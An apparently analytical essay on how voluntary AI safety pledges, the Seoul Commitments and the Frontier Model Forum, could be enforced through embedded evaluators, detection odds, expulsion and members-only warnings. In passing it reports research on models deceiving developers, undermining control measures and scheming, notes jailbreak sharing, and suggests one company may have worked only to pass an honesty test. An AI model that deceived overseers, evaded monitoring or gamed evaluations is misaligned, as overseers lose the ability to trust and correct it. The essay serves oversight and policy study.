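Two METR projects in early 2026 went further than a review of public documents could. In one, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development, to check whether its argument was adequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

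The other project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. METR was studying whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Four of the Forum's six members took part, making the project the closest thing so far to a common inspection. But the companies volunteered, and METR studied only one danger, so a firm could have done well while ignoring other parts of its framework.

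Neither project put evaluators inside a company for long. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before release, when it was almost finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because this testing comes too late for some of the worst risks, which arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument about procedures is hard to dispute, because tests of a finished model cannot show whether the company assessed risks during training, as it promised.

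Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works on an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The terms also cover conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes.

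Two of the assessors have published more detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers can tell what it was not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Before the visit began, Transluce set out what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under.

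The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September, Altman had promised evaluators the same level of access as employees, in response to Anthropic's similar pledge. The arrangement instead limits access to an agreed subject, so an assessor who hears an odd remark about something else may have no right to look at the relevant files.

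Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that access alone may not achieve much. Evaluators also need enough staff and time, and their findings have to influence the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to confirm or refute each one. Applying that method to the promises in a safety framework would come close to auditing compliance. But the two OpenAI pilots that Apollo and Transluce describe examine whether models deceive or resist their developers, so they could easily miss a decision to ignore a threshold for biological weapons.

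### Why these contracts are not club monitoring

Each of these arrangements is a contract between one company and one evaluator. Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Forum's criteria required them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling a newer pledge, the White House Accord. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, it would still be a signatory and a member of the Forum. DeepSeek, which is neither, could invite METR in without joining any group.

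A company's choice of its own examiner is only part of the objection. A club can identify shirkers only if it requires all members to admit inspectors, including firms with something to hide. Factories certified under ISO 14001 also paid for their audits, but all had to pass an audit against the same standard. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, likewise inspects all its members' plants, even if their managers would prefer it didn't.

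Under private contracts, the companies most willing to be examined are probably those that expect to do well. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the 20 signatories. Neither has agreed to have its lapses compared with another signatory's on a common scale, and their assessors have no club body to report to. An assessor that hopes to be invited back also has some reason to soften its criticism, though the right to publish without a veto protects against this.

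The arrangements could still influence other firms. If customers and governments came to expect a resident evaluator, a developer that refused one would look suspicious. But this pressure would come from stakeholders, and it would work just as well on a company that had never signed a commitment.

### What chance a shirker runs

In the simple model of joining and shirking, $q$ is the chance that a shirker is caught and loses the credential, so it cannot exceed the chance that somebody discovers the breach, which varies enormously from one promise to another.

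| Breach | Evidence needed | Who can find it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm publishes no framework | Its website | Anyone, as METR and The Midas Project showed | Nearly certain |
| The framework omits something the pledge requires | The framework, and a standard to judge it by | Specialist readers such as METR or Schaffelder and colleagues | High for a missing section, much lower for a vague one |
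| The firm skips a promised test, or goes ahead with a model that exceeds its threshold | Internal records, staff or unreleased models | Embedded assessors, if it falls within their subject; otherwise insiders who leak | Low at most signatories |

Nobody has measured the chance of discovering a private breach, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose assessors spend four months of the year at a company and their subject covers half of its safety commitments. They recognise a breach within their subject 80% of the time and manage to publish it 90% of the time. For a single breach at a random point in the year, the chance that they expose it is

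$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.12.$$

If there is also a 10% chance of a leak, somebody exposes the breach about 21% of the time. That is close to the one-in-five detection rate in the earlier example, where deterring a shirker in a one-period club took a further penalty of three and a half times what the shirker saved. At a company with no assessors, the chance of exposure is only the 10% from leaks. With assessors who stay all year and may look at everything, it rises to about 75%. That would exceed the two-thirds needed in the example to deter shirking without a further penalty, provided that every exposed shirker lost the credential.

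All of these inputs are guesses, and some breaches are easier to find than the calculation implies. A company that leaves its safety team understaffed for years gives assessors and potential leakers many chances to notice. At 21% a year, the chance of exposure within three years is about half. A rushed model release is harder to catch because it happens only once, and a company that knows when its assessors will leave can wait until they have gone.

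Timing also matters because developers are racing each other. Embedded assessors may see an AI system months before its release, but this shortens the period of secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if rivals hear about the system. Rivals learn nothing until the assessors publish, and OpenAI can ask for a delay.

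## Whether shirkers can be punished or expelled

The risk of being caught breaking a promise doesn't deter a firm that would keep the benefits of membership anyway. In the simple model of joining and shirking, $q$ therefore combines $d$, the chance that somebody discovers the breach, with $l$, the chance that the shirker then loses the credential.

$$q = d\,l$$

Suppose resident assessors discover three breaches in four, but one exposed shirker in ten loses the credential. Then $q$ is 7.5%. With $V = 60$ and $c = 40$, the club would need a further penalty of about 473 to deter shirking, nearly twelve times what the shirker saved. If exposed shirkers never lose the credential, $q$ is zero and better detection makes no difference.

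### What the rules allow

Neither grouping has published any penalty for a firm that breaks its promises. The Seoul text has no procedure for warning, suspending or expelling a signatory, and signatories receive no label that the sponsors could take back. The British government could presumably delete a name from its web page, but the page's record of changes shows no removals.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership page makes a record of safety a condition of joining but not of staying, and it doesn't describe how a company could lose its membership. The Forum's bylaws may well provide for removing members, as trade associations' bylaws usually do, but customers and investors can't rely on a rule they haven't seen. The Forum also appears never to have announced an expulsion. If Amazon or Meta has left, as the short list of members on its home page might suggest, outsiders can't tell whether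 the company resigned, stopped paying or failed to meet a standard of conduct.

Even a club willing to punish members would have to distinguish breaking a rule from rewriting it, because the Seoul text lets signatories' approaches "evolve" if they explain why. A company that raises its threshold a week before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old one has arguably kept its pledge. METR found that all 12 safety frameworks it compared included an update policy.

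### The missed deadline

Failing to publish a framework by February 2025 was the clearest breach of the Seoul Commitments, although a company that had stopped building frontier models might argue that it had nothing to report. The Midas Project faulted 10 of the 16 original signatories and gave six companies an F. Its highest grade, a B-minus, went to Anthropic. Eight of the 20 signatories still lacked a full framework in December 2025.

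xAI at least produced something. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project.

The British government's public response was mild. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what it was doing to make signatories honour their commitments. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that it expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, includes the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark did not name any company or mention any consequence, and all eight companies stayed on the list.

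### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, free for anyone to use, without any account of its safety testing. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that three weeks after the release Google published a six-page model card, a summary of how it built and tested the model. A longer report came in late June.

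In August 2025, 63 parliamentarians from across the UK accused Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul pledge. Their open letter, published as PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), relied mainly on Commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders help assess their models. Google had refused to tell journalists whether the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any model open to the public as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

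Both sides had a case. In the Seoul text, companies promise to assess risks before deployment and to be transparent with the public, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and doesn't define deployment. Google could say that it had tested in time and disclosed later. But letting anyone use a model for free is deployment in any ordinary sense, and a safety report that arrives months later is little help to people deciding whether to rely on the model.

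The government, as a sponsor, could have settled whether Google had complied. When a member of parliament asked in July how the government assessed Google's compliance, Clark repeated the general answer and welcomed Google's latest framework, as Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records. Google kept its place in both groupings. The campaign did get Google to confirm, in its reply, the government testing that it had earlier refused to discuss.

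The government has been less forthcoming. In January 2026 it was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A customer who wanted to avoid companies that refuse access could not find out from the government which ones they were.

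### Rules that companies read in their own favour

xAI, OpenAI and Google have all answered accusations by arguing that a rule did not apply to the model in question.

xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the limit didn't cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. Perhaps the threshold influenced xAI after all, or perhaps xAI only worked to pass the test.

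OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

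The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later said that Google had done additional evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

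The Seoul text allows similar defences because it covers only frontier models. Nolan reported that in 2025 OpenAI justified not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1 by saying that it was "not a frontier model".

In all these cases, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be precise. AI developers have the opposite incentive because they benefit from their own vague wording.

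### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy released in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

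Gallagher quotes a less obvious reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because any other finding could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But this pressure is a serious objection to strict rules that firms apply to themselves, because the more a finding would harm a firm, the less anyone can trust the firm to make it.

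Whether the change also broke the Seoul Commitments depends on how much the clause about evolving approaches allows. In Commitment IV, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. Read strictly, the clause lets a company change how it keeps this promise but not drop it. A more lenient reading would permit the change, because the clause covers approaches to all eight commitments and requires only public reasons, which Anthropic gave.

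No organization has the authority to decide which of these readings is correct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticizes an earlier revision of Anthropic's policy, made in May 2025, on the same grounds. Anthropic kept its standing in both groups after each revision.

### Why sponsors and members hold back

Anthropic is one of four Forum members that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Suppose the Forum's board voted on whether to expel one of them for this, with one vote per member and the accused company abstaining. Three of the five remaining voters would represent companies that had also weakened or dropped such pledges.

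Expelling a member would also harm the Forum. Members' fees fund it, so losing one of six equal payers would cut its income by a sixth. The expelled developer would stop receiving the Forum's warnings about new threats and stop contributing its own, while it went on building some of the world's most capable models. Expelling a leading developer may therefore make the public less safe, unlike banning a non-payer from a swimming club, which harms only that swimmer.

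Members have even less reason to act on a breach that outsiders haven't noticed. While the breach stays secret, stakeholders value the club's name at the full 60. If the club exposes and expels the shirker, the name is still worth 60 at best, and less if stakeholders start to doubt the other members. The honest members gain nothing from expulsion except deterring future shirkers. Once the breach is public, expulsion becomes more attractive because it can repair the damage to the name.

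The governments behind the Seoul Commitments don't compete with the signatories, but they have their own reasons to be lenient. Britain's AI Security Institute has no basis in legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, so it depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models. A government that publicly removed a company from the list might lose that access. It would also draw attention to the failure of an agreement it had announced as a "historic first". But the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has put some pressure on the government to be stricter, by asking it whether voluntary commitments remain sufficient or whether it is considering new legal requirements.

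### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law gives the Forum's members another reason for caution. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company unlawfully shut out by its competitors can sue for three times its losses. Courts are especially suspicious of group boycotts, in which competitors agree to refuse to deal with a rival or press others to refuse. They condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Five Supreme Court decisions show how courts might treat a safety club.

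| Case | What the group did | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) | Dress makers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran private tribunals to enforce the rule | Unlawful, even if the copying was itself wrongful |
| *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) | A gas association denied a burner its seal of approval, and utilities refused to supply gas for it | The maker could sue, having alleged that rivals influenced the tests and that the utilities joined a boycott |
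| *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) | The exchange made its members cut their wire connections to two Texas dealers, without explanation or a hearing | Unlawful without a fair procedure, although federal law required the exchange to regulate its members |
| *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) | A buying cooperative expelled an office-supply firm without notice or a hearing | Not automatically unlawful unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete |
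| *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) | Makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep out plastic conduit | Not immune from antitrust law; standard-setting needs safeguards against bias by interested members |

Expulsion from the Forum, with no further penalty, would most resemble the 1985 case. A developer that lost only its place at workshops and the right to call itself a member could still sell its models, so a court would probably weigh the expulsion's effects rather than condemn it outright. The more a club's credential is worth, the greater the legal risk of withdrawing it. If large customers or insurers began to insist on Forum membership, for example, the Forum would control something that developers needed in order to compete.

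Three Forum members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent computing power to other AI developers. If they agreed to stop serving a company the Forum had expelled, the arrangement would look much more like the dress makers' boycott.

A safety motive doesn't excuse every restriction either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. So an agreement among AI developers to test their models and publish the results would be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down together.

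The cases don't require a single procedure for expelling a member, and the 1985 decision held that the lack of a hearing didn't by itself make an expulsion illegal. But a club that wanted to survive a lawsuit would write its standards in advance and tie them to safety. It would tell an accused company which rule was at issue, share the evidence and let the company respond. People who don't work for competitors would decide the case and hear any appeal. The club could announce the result, but it would not urge customers or suppliers to stop doing business with the company. California courts impose similar duties of fairness on private associations whose membership has real economic importance.

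The Forum's board would be a poor judge of members' conduct because it consists of their representatives. Both groupings also lack common risk thresholds, so a company facing expulsion could fairly ask what level of risk it had exceeded, and the only number available might be one it had chosen itself. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle for the British government, which doesn't compete with AI developers and could remove a company from its own list if it acted fairly.

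### A model in which commitments work

In theory, voluntary commitments can restrain a race if the penalty for cheating affects the race itself. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors, models two developers competing for a large prize. In each round, each developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and works faster. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may cause a disaster and so lose everything it has gained.

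In the paper's main settings, the prize is 10,000, the race takes about 100 rounds, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. With a 60% chance of disaster, one developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. They end up with 30.8 each, although each would get 51 if both were safe.

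The risk of disaster determines whether this conflict exists. Let $v$ be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and $p$ the chance of disaster. Leaving aside the small income they earn along the way, the developers are jointly better off taking the risk when

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

Safe conduct tends to spread by imitation, without any agreement, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

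With $v = 1.5$, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, the developers would be better off safe but tend towards being unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact before they start. It takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down. Either its partner imposes this penalty, and may slow itself down by doing so, or an outside institution does. Some developers never join a pact, and are either always safe or never safe. Others join and cheat. The rest join and keep to the pact, but skip precautions when a rival won't join. Some of these also punish cheats, while others rely on those developers to do it. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most.

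When the risk is low, most developers take it and openly refuse to commit. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate. At higher levels of risk, most developers act safely without needing a pact. Some cheats survive if punishing them hurts the punisher a lot relative to the harm it does to the cheat. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results, though they are weaker in the middle range when the institution's penalty is smaller.

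The pact works partly because it is mutual. Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's policy change resembles the strategy of taking precautions only if rivals do too, whereas the Seoul pledge commits each signatory regardless of what the others do. The model also assumes that developers can see cheating soon after it happens, but they can rarely see a rival's internal decisions that quickly.

The penalty is also severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 in the main settings, half that of a careful developer. Neither grouping can impose anything comparable on a company. Cutting off its computing power might have that effect, but if competitors agreed to do so, they would risk having the agreement treated as the kind of boycott that antitrust law punishes most harshly. The power to punish would probably have to come from a government or from contracts that companies signed in advance. Han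 and colleagues also suggest contracts, and mention public reputation as another possible form of punishment.

This result is theoretical and uses no data from AI companies. The model also includes only the developers' gains, and it assumes that a disaster harms the developer that caused it but not its rival or the public. As a result, a race with a 30% chance of disaster counts as desirable in the model. That assumption may be reasonable for a product that fails in the market, but it would be badly wrong for biological weapons.

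### Punishment by outsiders

Stakeholders can stop trusting a company without waiting for a club to expel it, so $l$ need not be zero even if neither grouping ever acts. Staff who lose trust can leave. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and several senior safety researchers left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, joined Anthropic. Losing scarce experts to a rival hurts a company, and outsiders have good reason to take such departures seriously because those leaving have seen how the company works. But the company also loses some of the people most likely to object to the next breach or report it.

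*The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. It accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. The signers included Nobel laureates and at least one prominent advocate of faster AI development.

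More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement clearly didn't deter investors as a group. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it, and most buyers had probably decided by then.

The organisers said they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies it assessed, and the best in five of six areas. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement. The two judgements are compatible, since the best company in a field can still be unsafe. But Anthropic received one of the most prominent rebukes of the year despite having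 the best grade, while Mistral AI, which came last and had never published a framework, faced nothing similar.

The parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind only partly fits this pattern. Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short and limited as Google's. DeepMind is headquartered in London, so it was an obvious target for British politicians whether or not its promises were stronger than Meta's.

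If critics punish the gap between what a company promises and what it does, they may discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one company promises 90 units of care and delivers 60, while another promises 30 and delivers 20. The first is three times as careful, but its gap is three times as large, so it gets three times the criticism. The easiest way for it to reduce that criticism is to promise less. Weakening a pledge also draws criticism, as it did for Anthropic, but a company may prefer to be criticized once for that than to risk a new accusation with every model it releases.

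Grading every company on the same scale avoids this problem. Seven outside reviewers assessed companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, and the results counted against weak performers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index also covers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul pledge. But xAI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba ignored the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A poor grade also does a company little harm unless customers, staff or governments act on it, and a company that has never marketed itself on safety has less to fear from them than Anthropic does.

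## Services reserved for members

A club can withhold services as well as the reputation that comes with membership. Buchanan's swimmers joined to use the pool, regardless of what outsiders thought of them. The Forum also has a members-only service, a private channel for warnings about threats to AI models. If those warnings are valuable enough, losing them would hurt a member that shirked its commitments even if no customer heard about the breach.

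Most of what the Forum produces, however, is free to everyone.

| What the Forum produces | Who can use it | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that firms exchange under a 2025 agreement | Members only | Club good |
| Test data and guidance based on those exchanges | Members, unless the Forum shares them more widely | Club good for now |
| Expert working groups | Members' staff and the outsiders they invite | Club good with a few guests |
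| Issue briefs, technical reports and a scale for rating jailbreaks | Anyone | Public good |
| Research that the AI Safety Fund pays for | Anyone, apart from some hazardous test data | Mostly a public good |

### How members share warnings

All the Forum's members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections. Before then, the Forum had arranged some simpler exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the new arrangement to members and lists three kinds of information:

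- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including evidence of who is responsible and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

The agreement permits members to share information but apparently doesn't require them to. It also restricts how they may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. A company that hears about a rival's alarming new capability may therefore test its own models for that capability, but may not use the information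 to build a better product. The Forum hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that broke this rule.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said the arrangement's first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. There is good evidence that members use the arrangement, but very little about how much it helps them, because the Forum gave no examples or figures.

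The best-documented use concerns a commercial threat. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and the Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly to copy a developer's model. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. They have an obvious financial reason to do this, but the Forum also considers copying a safety risk because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

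Even here, members have shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security. The most useful details are narrow, such as the pattern that identifies a network of fraudulent accounts. A company that bans such a network could save its rivals from having to discover it themselves, but only if it tells them quickly. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation.

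### What a shirker would lose

The warnings are a club good in Buchanan's original sense, because the Forum can keep outsiders from seeing them and one firm's use doesn't leave less for others. The Forum also faces a version of Buchanan's crowding problem, since each new member brings more warnings but adds another place from which sensitive information could leak.

The simple model of joining and shirking needs only one change to include such services. Let $B$ be their value to a member, and suppose a shirker that the club catches loses them along with the credential. Complying then beats shirking when

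$$q(sV + B + F) \ge c,$$

and an honest firm joins when $sV + B \ge c$. With the earlier values of $V = 60$ and $c = 40$, full compliance, and a club that catches one shirker in five, $B$ must be at least 140 if there is no further penalty. A fine of 140 would deter shirking equally well, but a service has an advantage that a fine lacks. If only half the members comply, the club's name is worth 30, and an honest firm will leave however heavily the club fines shirkers. A service worth more than 10 would keep it in.

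A valuable members-only service also stays useful when the public stops trusting the club. For example, a good warning about a jailbreak helps members whatever customers think of the Forum. But if the club rarely catches members that break their commitments, the service will attract careless firms too.

Nobody has published an estimate of $B$ for the Forum. The largest developers have their own security teams and can get some of the same information elsewhere. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, the White House promised in an April 2026 memorandum on distillation that the government would tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved. The promise isn't limited to Forum members. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is still outside the Forum, which suggests that a leading developer can do without the warnings, though perhaps at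 some disadvantage. A start-up with a small security team would probably value them more, but it can't meet the Forum's test of technical strength.

Cutting off a member would also deprive the others of its warnings. Suppose each of six members produces warnings worth 4 to each of the other five. An expelled firm loses 20, but the remaining firms lose 4 each, also 20 in total. The threat of expulsion is more believable against a member that reads everyone else's warnings and contributes none, because the others lose nothing by expelling it.

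A second difficulty is that a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new capability may be revealing that its model has crossed the risk threshold the company set for itself. If the Forum punished members on the basis of these warnings, members would stop giving them. The Forum makes a similar point about government, arguing that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to legal reporting duties. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, avoids this problem by sending inspectors, so it doesn't have to rely on what operators volunteer. The Forum would likewise need another way to find breaches before it could safely use the channel as a reward for good conduct.

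The Forum also intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring exchanges with governments. Making the service less exclusive would weaken the sanction, but it makes sense for safety. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is dangerous at all of them, and a serious accident at an outsider could damage the members' reputations too. Withholding a warning to punish a company would put the public at risk. A club with this kind of service therefore has to choose, for each warning, between preserving the value of membership and keeping everyone safe.

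### What the Forum gives away

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The most recent cover subjects such as security for AI agents and testing models in several languages. One brief from 2025 proposes three tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests: public, trusted experts and the company alone. The Forum thus has a rule of thumb for what to give away, based on how dangerous the information is rather than on who has paid for it.

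In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyber attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an assessor scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited comments from anyone until 21 December. Executives from all five members other than Meta endorsed the scale.

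The AI Safety Fund is the Frontier Model Forum's most expensive benefit for non-members. The four founding members and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023, and the Forum puts its size at $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in late 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The second group includes universities, companies and research groups such as Apollo Research, which received money to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users. On these figures, less than $3 million remains. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that the institute was closing and the Forum took over.

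One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it even if they have no link to the Forum. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons but was withholding them until reviewers had judged whether releasing them would be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the fund's first grants to research on models that companies had already deployed.

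Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's listed donors, but they can use the research just as the founders can, and so can DeepSeek. Public goods are normally hard to finance because people can use them without paying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that associations solve this problem by attracting members with a private service and using their dues to pay for work that benefits everyone. The Forum may work partly this way, with the private warnings giving companies a reason to keep paying for the public reports. But the founders began the fund well before the sharing agreement existed, so they must have had other reasons, such as the industry's reputation or influence over future rules.

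### What signatories get from Seoul

The Seoul Commitments offer no comparable service. They don't promise signatories shared warnings, research money, a seat at later summits or help from a government institute. Alibaba and other companies attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, before there was a pledge to sign. Alibaba has never signed.

Access to government testers would be valuable, since they can find dangerous flaws that a company has missed and may know about threats that it doesn't, but developers get this access through separate agreements. Meserole told Congress that many already have their own voluntary channels to the American government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A signatory has no published right to such an arrangement, and a company that never signed can still negotiate one. Signing may have made some of these conversations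 easier, but a government that wants early access to an important model has good reason to talk to its developer whether or not the developer has signed.

So $B$ is close to zero for a signatory. The British government could raise $B$ by reserving some testing or briefings for companies that keep their commitments. But it would then face a worse version of the Forum's problem, because the developers that broke their commitments would be the ones whose models it most needed to test.

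### The learning account

The analysis so far assumes that companies behave well when it benefits them. The sociological account of voluntary programs gives more weight to learning. A program brings companies' staff together, spreads methods that work and makes those methods normal. In time, an engineer would be embarrassed to skip a safety test, much as a surgeon would be to skip handwashing.

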